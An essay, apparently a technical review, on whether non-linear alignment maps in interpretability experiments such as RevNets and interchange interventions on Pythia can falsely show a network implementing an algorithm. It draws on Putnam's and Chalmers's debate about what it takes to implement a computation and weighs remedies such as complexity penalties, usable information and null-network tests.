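In the network trained on And-Or-And, linear maps at the second layer reached an IIA of about 1 for that algorithm and about 0.75 for And-Or. In the network trained on And-Or, they reached about 1 for And-Or and about 0.65 for And-Or-And. With RevNets, the gap between the two algorithms almost disappeared in the first network, and both scored 1 in the second.

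To fit And-Or to the first network, a map has to undo part of the network's computation. And-Or-And stores the same values for a base input where only A holds and one where none of the equalities holds, because "A and B" and "B and C" are false in both cases. But under And-Or, an intervention that sets B to true should give True for the first input and False for the second. The RevNet must have relied on small leftover differences between states that the network's algorithm treats as identical.

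This is the paper's clearest evidence that a non-linear map can make a network appear to implement an algorithm it doesn't. Simple memorization can't explain the result, because the test used newly sampled objects. The success of linear maps is less surprising, since training had put each variable in its own group of neurons. It is more informative that linear maps didn't fit the other algorithm, but they might still miss the right one in a network that stores its variables non-linearly.

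In the later layers of networks trained on the task without a prescribed algorithm, linear maps fitted And-Or better than And-Or-And, for which their IIA approached 0.5. Yet Sutter and colleagues suspected that these networks might use And-Or-And. Simpler maps had matched it well early in training, though not later, and a single-layer RevNet of width 4 still matched it almost perfectly. No single-layer RevNet, whatever its width, matched And-Or perfectly in the second layer. They hypothesized that the network first stores And-Or-And's variables simply and later non-linearly. The IIA scores do not determine whether to trust the linear maps or the RevNets.

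### Indirect object identification in Pythia

For the language experiments, Sutter and colleagues used the algorithm whose one inner variable is the order of the names. They tested it on four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. In each model, they intervened in the middle layer and assigned half of the latent coordinates to the variable. Only the two largest models learned the task.

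Non-linear maps nevertheless reached perfect IIA in randomly initialized models of all four sizes. They also fitted the algorithm to the trained 31M and 70M models, but less accurately, so these two small models matched the algorithm better before training than after. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the hidden states of small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes their information harder to extract. Whatever the cause, IIA under these maps doesn't measure how well a model does the task.

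They followed the 410M model through its training, which took 143,000 steps. It began to do the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including with random weights |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Mostly high, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Rises roughly with the model's accuracy and is nearly perfect only at the end |

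The first row is more striking given how Pythia learns this task. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that the models prefer the wrong name for a period during training. In the 410M model, this preference was strongest at step 2,000. At that step, the attention head that later contributes most to suppressing the repeated name gave its second mention only 6% of its attention, compared with 72% at the next checkpoint measured. An eight-layer map that succeeds on the random model, or at step 1,000, is therefore very unlikely to have captured the mechanism the model eventually uses.

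Sutter and colleagues thought the four-layer map's dip might come from a phase in which the model predicts common words mostly regardless of context. If so, the phase was short, because by step 2,000 the repeated name affected the model's predictions, although in the wrong direction.

The search for a map was unreliable. In the random 31M model, the map's loss barely moved between training steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. The search lasted about 7,800 steps, so it would have failed if it had stopped slightly earlier. Sutter and colleagues also tried five other versions of the 410M model, trained from different random seeds. One version never learned the task. Another learned it, but the search found no good non-linear map, which they attributed to poor training of the map. A low IIA from a RevNet may therefore reflect only a failed search.

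### New names

In the main experiments, the training and test sentences could share names. When Sutter and colleagues gave the two sets entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the random 410M model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still reached perfect IIA, and the linear map did reasonably well.

The paper's discussion mentions only that the map failed to generalize, but the contrast between the two models is more important because it suggests that the map for the random model had memorized names rather than sentences. A trained model's later layers can already copy a name from the context, so the map only has to control which name they copy. A random model has no such mechanism, so the map probably had to learn, separately for each name, which hidden states make the random layers above it favour that name. What it learned would be useless for a name that was not in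 its training data.

The random model works as a control, like Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary labels for probes. With shared names, the non-linear map scores perfectly on both the random and the trained model, so its success is almost no evidence of what training produced. With new names, the map succeeds only on the trained model, so it must depend on something that model has learned.

The map's success with new names doesn't show that the 410M model implements the algorithm. The map could still compute the order of the names, while the model only copies a name. The 31M and 70M models would have provided a better test, since they have learned a good deal about language but can't do this task. If a map for one of them also worked with new names, it would be supplying a general version of the missing step, not a memorized list. Sutter and colleagues report the new-name test only for the 410M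 model.

### Why the preference for linear maps is an intuition

Sutter and colleagues leaned towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task because linear IIA followed the 410M model's accuracy more closely than non-linear IIA did, though they said they could not formalise this intuition.

Part of it is defensible, because a model that can't do a task doesn't implement an algorithm that solves it, so a good test should give that model a low score. Deep RevNets fail this requirement. But a map that is too weak can meet it and still give low scores to capable models that store the variable non-linearly. The linear map's high score on the fully trained model is some evidence that this didn't happen here, but the question remains open for the third layer of the equality network.

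Requiring IIA to follow the model's accuracy doesn't single out linear maps either. With one-layer and two-layer RevNets, IIA also became perfect only as training advanced. It followed accuracy less closely than with linear maps, but no principle determines how closely it must do so.

Linear maps sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may have partly learned the task themselves. A map that only moved the model's own variable from one input to another would probably inherit most of the model's mistakes.

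## Whether the proof empties the idea of implementing an algorithm

If a network that solves a task implements almost every algorithm for it, then saying it implements a particular one adds little to saying it solves the task. Philosophers met this problem decades earlier, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to run a program.

### A rock that runs every program

In his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state. The simplest kind takes no input, so each state always leads to the same successor. Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's construction in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* before criticizing it.

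Suppose we watch a rock for four minutes. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Let s1 be the collection of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second, and so on. We can then match the rock to an automaton that alternates between A and B, or to one that cycles through A, B and C:

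| Minute | Rock | Two-state automaton | Three-state automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A | A |
| 2 | s2 | B | B |
| 3 | s3 | A | C |
| 4 | s4 | B | A |

For the two-state automaton, we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4". For the three-state automaton, we define A as "s1 or s4", B as s2 and C as s3. We change only the definitions, not the rock.

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, made a similar argument about the wall behind him. He said it was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but that a deeper problem would remain. We define a carburettor by its physical effects, but a computer by the 0s and 1s we assign to its physical states. Searle concluded that nothing computes except under somebody's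 interpretation.

*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) applies the name "Wordstar problem" to neural networks, where an arbitrary map could encode virtually any logic in any network.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. To implement an automaton, a system has to make the right transitions reliably. If it were in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it would have to move to one that counts as B. A slight change in the rock's surroundings could have sent it into a state the mapping doesn't include. The mapping also omits any states the automaton didn't reach on this run. Bishop later rejected the requirement of reliable transitions in *Counterfactuals cannot count* and defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, limited to a finite period.

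The requirement excludes less than one might expect. Chalmers showed that a system with a clock and a dial can meet it for every automaton without inputs. The clock reliably runs through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. The dial's settings provide spare states for the parts of the automaton that the run didn't reach.

Inputs make matching harder, because one state can then have several successors. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. If we add a dial and an input record to the first machine, it implements the second.

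Chalmers concluded that these automata are too simple to capture computation, because their states have no parts. He proposed automata whose states are lists of components, just as a computer's state includes the contents of each memory location. Each component must correspond to a separate physical region, and the physical system's transitions must match the automaton's for every combination of component values.

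An input record in each region is no longer enough for a false match, because a component's next value may also depend on the other components. Every region must now record the states of all the components as well as the input. With three components, the records roughly triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long. Chalmers dismissed such systems as physically unrealistic, though it troubled him that his definition would count them as implementations. He suggested also requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but left the details to future work.

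### Why the theorem gets past this reply

The 2025 proof uses both of these tricks. Different inputs produce different hidden states, so each hidden state records its input. Each latent coordinate also identifies the whole state, as each region does in Chalmers's enormous system.

The proof treats each coordinate as a real number with unlimited precision, which can label any of countably many states, so the network doesn't have to grow. Activations with limited precision could still encode many states. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 50,000. Twenty such numbers could record a prompt of twenty tokens, and language models have thousands of activations at each token position.

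The theorem also satisfies the requirement for counterfactuals, at least for the interventions researchers perform. It covers the result of every permitted swap, including swaps that create combinations of values no ordinary input produces.

The remaining requirement is that variables occupy separate physical regions. If each variable must have its own neurons, the map can't mix neurons and the proof fails. But this is constructive abstraction, which also rules out networks that store a variable along a direction, such as the two-neuron example with a 20° rotation. If we let latent coordinates count as separate parts, an unrestricted map can create the separation.

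Chalmers had warned that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can determine each component's value, we lose the sense that independent components are interacting. He also suspected that requiring a separate region for each component was too strict, since a computer with virtual memory can store the same variable in different places at different times. How far to relax this requirement was an open question in 1996, and the dispute about alignment maps is a version of it.

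A good restriction can still allow a system to implement more than one algorithm, because the idea of implementation becomes empty only if every system implements everything. Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts that systems can do this, as when a computer runs two programs.

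### Implementing without explaining

In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem by separating implementation from explanation. They say a system implements an algorithm, relative to a class of permitted maps, if some map in the class re-expresses the system so that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the result. They are inclined to call this implementation even when the class contains every invertible function.

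Their reason comes from the interventionist theory of causal explanation, in which explaining an outcome means finding what makes a difference to it and being able to say what would have happened otherwise. An unrestricted map lets us answer every what-if question we can ask about the algorithm, and change one variable while leaving the others as they were. Geiger and colleagues suggest reading the proof constructively, as a method for controlling a network through any suitable algorithm.

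They think such an implementation may still explain very little, because we almost always want to understand more than one fixed behaviour of one system at one time. We usually observe a small sample of what a system does and want to predict the rest. We may also want to know how it will behave after more training. Most tasks also have no precise boundaries.

Suppose a child solves the hierarchical equality task with pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also be able to solve it with arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. If she fails with arrows, she could at best judge sameness for faces, not sameness in general.

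This position is consistent, but it leaves the word "implements" with very little content. Putnam drew a similar conclusion about the mind, arguing that if every system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs, then a theory that identifies mental states with implementing the right automaton reduces to behaviourism. For a neural network, "implements this algorithm" would mean little more than that the network solves the task, is large enough and keeps its inputs distinct. Researchers can check all three conditions without interchange interventions.

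### Control by a map that contains the algorithm

The control that Geiger and colleagues describe is real, but we probably learn little about the network from it. In the earlier two-neuron network for a AND b, the unrestricted map carried out every step of an algorithm that uses a OR b, while the network only added two numbers.

A person could do the same with pencil and paper. She would run the OR algorithm by hand and insert one of two stored hidden states, depending on whether she wanted the network to output 1 or 0. She would also control the output perfectly. Similarly, someone could test numbers for primality and turn on a lamp for each prime. She would be using an algorithm to control the lamp, but the lamp wouldn't implement a primality test.

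The ability to change one variable alone is no better as evidence. In the OR example with base 00, an intervention meant to change only the OR moves both neurons from 0 to 2 and preserves only the label that the map gave to the base input.

Alignment maps differ in how much of the algorithm they can carry out, though Geiger and colleagues could fairly reply that every map, even a rotation, does some of the computation. No rotation of the inputs can compute whether x1 equals x2, so if a rotation gives a coordinate that encodes only whether they are equal, the network must have computed it. A successful intervention is evidence about the network only to the extent that the map could not have produced the same success with a different algorithm.

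They also suggest that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and write that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This understates the problem, because although such networks failed for the algorithm that stores x1, they fitted others almost perfectly, and also fitted the name-order algorithm to language models with random weights.

### When a hidden state represents something

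An algorithm's variables usually have meanings, such as "the second pair matches", so saying that a network implements it suggests that some part of the network represents the same thing. Geiger and colleagues use three conditions for this, which they take from earlier work by Harding:

- **Information:** the state carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
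- **Misrepresentation:** the state can be wrong about the property.

The variable E2 in the hierarchical equality algorithm meets all three. It records whether x3 equals x4, and the answer depends on it. If we set it to False when the two objects match, it misrepresents them and the algorithm gives the wrong answer.

The conditions are harder to apply to the circuit that stores only D1, which records whether x1 equals x2, and D2, the final answer. To set the algorithm's E1 to True in this circuit, we have to fix D1 at True and replace the rule for D2 with one that checks only whether x3 equals x4. Geiger and colleagues conclude that no set of the circuit's states can represent the equality, so they identify its representation with this operation. This stretches the idea of representation a long way, because only the experimenter performs the operation.

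Misrepresentation raises another difficulty. Suppose a network compares objects correctly except for one mismatched pair, which it treats as a match, and so gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that it misrepresents the pair. But an algorithm with that exception built into its variable would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network would misrepresent nothing. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer an algorithm that fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest two possible reasons to prefer it: the larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or the simpler algorithm may predict more.

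This condition also suggests a test for alignment maps, although they don't propose one. If a map identifies the input and computes the variable itself, its coordinates can have the correct value even when the network gets the input wrong. If the map has found a variable the network uses, the coordinates should have a wrong value for some of the network's mistakes. Researchers could check this by copying the coordinates from inputs the network gets wrong into other runs and seeing whether they act as the correct value or a wrong one. The test wouldn't work for every mistake, because a network can compute a variable correctly and go wrong later.

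### Naturalness and independent content

Some philosophers would instead exclude strange maps because they rely on unnatural states. The state "s1 or s3" groups moments in a rock's history that have nothing in common, so it doesn't seem to be a real state of the rock. Chalmers doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude these maps. The line is even harder to draw in neural networks, because a weighted sum of thousands of neurons may look arbitrary and still be what the next layer uses.

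Chalmers's suggestion of a uniform mechanism is more precise. It would exclude the map in the proof, which assigns a hidden state to each new combination separately. But a trained reversible network applies one function, however complicated, to every input, so uniformity alone doesn't exclude the non-linear maps that researchers train.

Another proposal is to settle what a system's states represent before asking what it computes, and permit only maps that respect those contents. This would rule out many false matches if we had an account of content that didn't depend on the algorithm. We often have one for a network's inputs and outputs. But the content of an inner variable like E1 seems to depend largely on what causes it and what it affects. We learn those causes and effects by dividing the network into variables, which already requires a map. Geiger and colleagues also point out that naturalness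 and independent content both go beyond what a purely interventionist account of explanation can justify.

### Whether prediction selects a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues prefer to judge a map by whether the resulting explanation predicts new behaviour. They expect it to do so when the algorithm's variables correspond to encodings that are "native to how the system works". If the network's own processing puts arrows and faces into the same format, a variable for sameness should take the right value for both, but there is little reason to expect this if the encoding exists only through an elaborate map.

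They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on variations of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two bounds might switch from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. They add that learning systems tend towards compact solutions that generalise, which is a reason to try simple algorithms first.

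The choice of test inputs matters as much as the choice of map. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2. It copies x1 to an inner neuron, copies that neuron to the output, and ignores x2. The proposed algorithm copies its single input y to an inner variable and then to the output. We match y to x2 and the inner variable to the inner neuron, and test only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Every test succeeds, including interventions on the inner variable, because x1 and x2 are equal in all the tested inputs. But the match wrongly implies that x2 determines the output. On the input (1, 0), the network outputs 1 and the algorithm predicts 0.

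No restriction on the form of the map would have prevented this, because the match just pairs individual neurons with variables. Limiting the explanation to inputs where x1 equals x2 would make its predictions correct, but x2 still wouldn't cause the output. The explanation was therefore wrong even for (0, 0), and the failure on (1, 0) only revealed the error. Predictive success is evidence that we have found the right mechanism, but it doesn't make the explanation right. That evidence is always limited, because for any finite set of tests, someone could build a network that passes them all and behaves differently on the next input.

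Judging maps by how well they predict doesn't single out linear ones either. When the test sentences contained only new names, the non-linear map did better than the linear one on the trained language model, though it failed on the random model. In the experiment with three equalities, maps built from reversible networks fitted the wrong algorithm even on newly sampled objects. Sutter and colleagues note that their trained maps generalise, although the map in their proof amounts to overfitting, and leave explaining this to future work. One possible reason is that a map, like a network, can learn a general rule. In that case, high IIA on new inputs may show only that the map generalises.

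A stricter test would examine the network's behavior on new inputs without interventions. Every correct algorithm predicts the same right answers, so the useful evidence would come from the inner variables. For example, when a network is first given arrows as inputs, we could check whether it tends to succeed when the coordinate for sameness has the right value and fail when it doesn't. A map that computes sameness by itself would have trouble passing this test, because its coordinate could be right whether or not the network succeeded.

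Geiger and colleagues think prediction can partly justify focusing on linear maps, but they expect the right restriction to vary between kinds of systems and tasks. That seems right, especially since experiments in *Parasite Features* (November 2026) showed that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features. But "native" needs a more definite meaning. Otherwise, we would have to know how a network works before choosing the maps we use to find out. Neuroscience's linear criterion was at least definite, because it referred to what a single downstream neuron could compute.

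Learning may provide another. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* recommends judging an encoding in relation to the dataset and the learning algorithm. Researchers could apply this by fixing an alignment map, training the network further on a related task, and checking whether the map still finds the variable. If it does, but fails on a comparable network that never learned the original task, that would be good evidence that the network uses the variable. A failure after the further training would be harder to interpret, since training can also move a variable that the network uses.

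## Limits on a map's complexity and on what later layers can use

Allowing only linear maps is one way to avoid the 2025 theorem's conclusion. The most familiar alternative, which comes from the debate about probes, is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. Sutter and colleagues list the remedies that probing researchers tried, including control tasks, description length and curves of accuracy against complexity, and note that none of them settled the debate. Arora and colleagues have applied control tasks to causal maps. Sutter and colleagues' plots of IIA against the width and depth of a RevNet amount to a rough complexity curve. Description length seems to have been used only for probes.

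A curve of IIA against map complexity doesn't rule out any map, so researchers still have to decide how much complexity is too much. The curve is most useful for comparisons, such as between a trained network and a random copy. Description length would go further by combining IIA and complexity into one number.

### Charging a map for its parameters

A rotation of a layer with 16 neurons, as in the hierarchical equality network, has 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 free parameters. A RevNet with ten layers and width 16 has 5,600 parameters if the small networks F and G each have one hidden layer. Each small network maps 8 numbers to 16 units and back to 8, which requires 280 weights and biases, and there are two in each of the ten layers.

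Suppose that the rotation reaches an IIA of 0.90 and the RevNet 0.99, and that True and False are equally common. Learning the algorithm's answer to one intervention is then worth 1 bit. A map that is right with probability p, whichever the answer, explains this much of it:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A standard approximation assigns ½ log₂ N bits to each parameter, where N is the number of interventions. The net saving is the number of bits explained minus the total assigned to the parameters.

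| Map | Parameters | Bits explained per intervention | Net saving with 10,000 interventions | Net saving with 1.28 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, IIA 0.90 | 120 | 0.53 | 4,500 | 678,000 |
| RevNet, IIA 0.99 | 5,600 | 0.92 | −28,000 | 1,120,000 |

The rotation wins with 10,000 interventions, but the RevNet wins with the 1.28 million that Sutter and colleagues used. The result switches at about 119,000. Researchers can create more interventions just by pairing inputs differently, so they can determine which map wins by choosing how many interventions to use.

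The penalty on parameters doesn't exclude false matches either. If a RevNet of this size reached an IIA of 0.80 on a random network, it would explain about 356,000 bits over 1.28 million interventions, against a penalty of 57,000 bits. It would be easy to test whether an online code, which penalizes slow learning instead of parameters, does better. It might, because a map that has to carry out the algorithm itself should need more examples to learn.

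Limiting the number of parameters doesn't reliably favour linear maps. In a layer of 24 neurons, a rotation has 276 free parameters, while a single-layer RevNet of width 4 has 224 under the same assumption about F and G. A RevNet with this depth and width also fitted the And-Or-And algorithm almost perfectly in later layers where the IIA of linear maps approached 0.5.

### Information that an observer can use

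Instead of pricing complexity, researchers could ask who is supposed to use the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to an observer with limited abilities. Let V be the set of predictors the observer can use, which must include the option of ignoring the evidence. The usable information that X provides about Y is

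I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest after seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with fixed error variance, the difference is proportional to the share of variance that a linear regression explains.

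Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference between usable information and mutual information with an encrypted message. The message and its encrypted version contain the same information about any topic, because someone with unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though it can't create mutual information under the data-processing inequality. A network's layers can also create usable information without adding mutual information.

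Othello-GPT provides a small example. Suppose m (whose disc it is) and t (whose turn it is) are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with probability ½. The disc's colour depends on m × t, so m and t together determine it and share 1 bit of mutual information with it. An observer limited to weighted sums of m and t has 0 bits of usable information, because no weighting does better than guessing. An observer with one hidden layer can use the full bit.

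The definition makes the dependence on the observer explicit, but doesn't specify which observer to use. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the network component whose access to information the researcher wants to measure. This generalizes the usual argument for linear probes. A language model's final layer computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities, so a probe with the same architecture is a linear probe. For other components, the principle may require a different kind of probe.

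They applied it to attention heads, the only components of a transformer that combine information from several tokens. Their probe had the same form as an attention head, but they trained new weights for it to recover a sentence's grammatical tree. English sentences contained about 31.2 bits of information about their trees, and the probe extracted up to 28.0 of these from BERT. A more restricted probe, like those in earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so its arbitrary restriction had concealed information that an attention head could use. The probe did not score as highly on an untrained model.

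### What the principle permits in a transformer

Pimentel and colleagues developed the principle for probes, and it seems that nobody has yet used it to choose alignment maps. We can work out what it would allow in the residual stream by taking each component that reads a hidden state and asking whether it could extract the colour of a disc from m and t:

| Reader | What it computes from the hidden state | Could it extract m × t? |
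|---|---|---|
| Final output layer | A weighted sum for each token | No |
| One MLP neuron with ReLU | One weighted sum, with negatives set to zero | No |
| Whole MLP | Weighted sums of many neurons | Yes |
| Attention score, query from another token | A weighted sum, with weights set by the other token | No |
| Attention score, token attending to itself | A sum of products of weighted sums | Yes |

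An MLP needs only two neurons to check whether m and t are equal. One computes m + t and the other computes −m − t, with negative results set to zero. Their outputs add up to 2 if m and t are equal and 0 if they differ. When a token attends to itself, the attention head can take m from one weighted sum and t from another and multiply them.

The principle therefore supports linear maps just before the output, and where the component reading the hidden state is as small as a single neuron. It doesn't support them in the middle of a transformer, where the next component is a whole MLP. It still excludes some encodings, because most language models normalize the hidden state before each component reads it, and components then can't use information stored only in the state's length.

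Limiting a map to what later layers can use is better justified than setting a parameter budget, because the network's design determines the limit. But researchers still have to choose which later parts of the network to consider, and the choice matters a great deal. The eight-layer RevNets that fitted random Pythia models were applied at the middle layer, with half of each model's layers after it. If researchers consider all of those remaining layers, the limit might well allow these RevNets.

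A more basic problem is that the principle measures what a component could use rather than what it uses. When Pimentel and colleagues replaced their trained probe with BERT's actual attention heads, no head produced weights that closely resembled a grammatical tree. BERT might spread information about the tree over several heads, but the probe's success didn't show that BERT used that information.

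The two-neuron network for a AND b has the same problem. A component with the same architecture could compute a OR b if the threshold on h1 + h2 were lowered from 1.5 to 0.5, so OR would count as a usable variable under the principle, even though the actual component never distinguishes one true input from none. Testing with the component's actual weights would be stricter and would exclude OR here.

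Alignment maps raise a further difficulty because, unlike probes, they write hidden states as well as read them. Much of the power of the theorem's construction comes from writing, since it can choose a new state for every combination that a swap creates. A limit on reading might not restrict this. Xu and colleagues note that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a simple map could have a very complex inverse. A version of the principle for causal maps would therefore need a second limit, perhaps on what the components before the site can write.

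### Limits on stretching

Sun and Toneva (2026) set a different kind of limit in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, which studies how to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. In their theory, one linear map must approximately turn each layer's hidden state into the model's output, and another must do the reverse. Both maps must have an operator norm of at most 1, so they can't lengthen any vector.

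Sun and Toneva don't apply this limit to alignment maps. Applying it to both a map and its inverse would allow only the rotations that researchers already use, plus reflections and shifts. If neither a linear map nor its inverse can lengthen a vector, neither can shorten one, so the map must be a rotation or reflection. Allowing non-linear maps adds only shifts of the origin, provided that neither the map nor its inverse can increase the distance between two states.

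We could then loosen the limit gradually by letting the map change distances by at most a factor of L. This would address flexible maps' ability to exploit tiny leftover differences between states. In the third layer of the hierarchical equality network, the closest states with the same E1 and E2 were 0.00033 apart, compared with 0.085 at the input. A map would have to magnify distances about 260 times to restore the input separation for these states, but only about 11 times for states that differ in E1 or E2. Setting L between these values would make x1 much harder to recover than the equalities.

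The exact limit would still be arbitrary, and so would the distances. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 doesn't change the network's behavior, but it makes differences along that neuron 100 times as large. A map that broke the limit before this change might satisfy it afterwards.

Flexibility has drawbacks even within the linear family. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues report that rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more expressive maps, but adding a general linear map made spurious pathways easier to find. They still recommend more expressive maps when simple ones fail, as long as researchers check for such pathways.

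Sun and Toneva avoid choosing an alignment map in their experiments. They make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect the task, then check whether the hidden states of one network's variants resemble each other more than they resemble the other network's. On indirect object identification, agreement averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family but 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. They measure similarity with linear maps, but say that they chose these for ease of computation and that their theory doesn't require them.

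### Changes within a variable's block

Norm limits apply equally to every distortion of the hidden state, but some distortions can't affect an interchange intervention. Suppose a variable has eight latent coordinates. The intervention copies all eight, so applying any invertible function to them, even a non-linear one, wouldn't change the intervention's effect.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) make this precise in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* They start with a representation whose coordinates form blocks, one for each variable of the algorithm. Any invertible change of coordinates within each block, followed by any reordering of compatible coordinates, preserves every constructive abstraction built on those blocks, provided that the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one of these abstractions,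 though it may preserve others.

They use two binary variables, x1 and x2, to show what can go wrong. The new coordinates are y1, which is 1 if x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise, and y2, which equals x2. Setting x1 to 0 in the old coordinates means copying y2 into y1 in the new ones, so an intervention that sets one variable to a constant becomes an operation that depends on the current state. Apart from the names and a negation, this is the change of coordinates that made the circuit with D1 and D2 appear to contain E2.

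The result seems to explain why that match was suspicious, but it can't serve as a general test for alignment maps. If each neuron is a block, a 20° rotation also mixes blocks, and setting a rotated coordinate to a constant changes both neurons by amounts that depend on the current state. A rule against mixing neurons would therefore exclude the good match along with the bad one. Zaghw and colleagues study which changes preserve an existing abstraction, not how to find one. Their boundary is exact once the blocks are known, but finding the blocks in a language model is the original problem.

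Still, the theorem shows that a useful restriction must govern how a map separates one variable from another and from the rest of the hidden state, because non-linearity inside a variable's block is harmless. The theorem also means that the earlier parameter count was too high. If a rotation divides 16 coordinates into two blocks of eight, 56 of its 120 parameters only rotate coordinates within the blocks, leaving 64 that can affect a swap.

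### Comparison with networks that lack the algorithm

A last option is to keep the same family of maps and test how well the search does where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

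The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks. The researcher runs the full method on the trained network and on B null networks, such as copies with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

A small p means that few null networks matched the trained one. With B null networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so p can't go below 0.5 with one random network, and at least 20 are needed for it to fall below 0.05.

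The paper applied this test to probes. Linear probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing in every layer of BERT, but in no layer were they significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model. Probes for parts of speech were significantly better only in the middle layers. Because the test measures what training added, the other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, much of which comes from the word vectors and survives random processing.

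Applied to causal maps, the test would find that the eight-layer RevNet's perfect score on indirect object identification is not significant when the training and test sentences share names. Random models score just as well, so p would be 1. When the test sentences used new names, the RevNet succeeded only on the trained model, and that result could become significant if it held for enough random models. Checking this would take a lot of computation, because each random model needs its own search for a map. If a search failed, as searches with RevNets sometimes do, that random model's score would be too low.

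This test works with any map, including linear ones, which is useful because DAS can raise IIA in wide random networks. The usual threshold of 0.05 is a convention. The choice of null determines what the test can rule out. Comparing against random weights tests whether training mattered, while comparing against a partly trained checkpoint can test whether the match appeared before the network learned the task.

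*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such false discoveries "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all beat the null. It gives the example of a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If we judge explanations only by whether they reproduce the output, either neuron alone is enough. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, since the two neurons play identical roles. Richer interventions that set each neuron separately resolve this by showing that both affect the output, but the paper warns that researchers won't always know which interventions they need.

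For alignment maps, a harder null would be a network that solves the task with a different algorithm. Sutter and colleagues trained such a network on And-Or-And and found that RevNets can fit the wrong algorithm to it. A comparison with random weights could have missed this failure, because the trained network does solve the task, but not with the algorithm identified by the map. Researchers can build such networks for small tasks, but for most of what language models do, nobody knows how to train a comparable model that uses a known alternative algorithm.

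## Interventions that leave the network's normal range of states

Besides restricting the map or the networks used for comparison, researchers can restrict the hidden states that an intervention may create. The 2025 proof depends on having no such restriction. For the network that computes a AND b, the map sent new combinations to states such as (2, 3), which no input produces. The construction would fail if interventions could create only states that some input produces.

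Taken literally, that rule would also exclude most legitimate interventions. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines a divergent representation as a patched state outside the range of states that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose those states fill a disc of radius 1. Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that such swaps always stay within the range only if every value of each coordinate occurs together with every value of the others.

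The hand-built equality network meets this condition if we treat the two neurons for each pair as a unit. Its patched state in the earlier table, (1, 0, 0, 1), is the state that the input (1, 0, 0, 1) produces. A language model can almost never meet the condition, because its hidden state normally identifies the whole input, and a swap mixes information from two inputs. Some algorithms even require impossible combinations, such as setting a OR b to 1 when a and b are both 0.

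Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in language models. They tested Boundless DAS (on the price comparison task), mean-difference patching (which adds the difference between two classes' average hidden states), and sparse autoencoders (which rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned features). All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other.

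### Harmless and pernicious divergence

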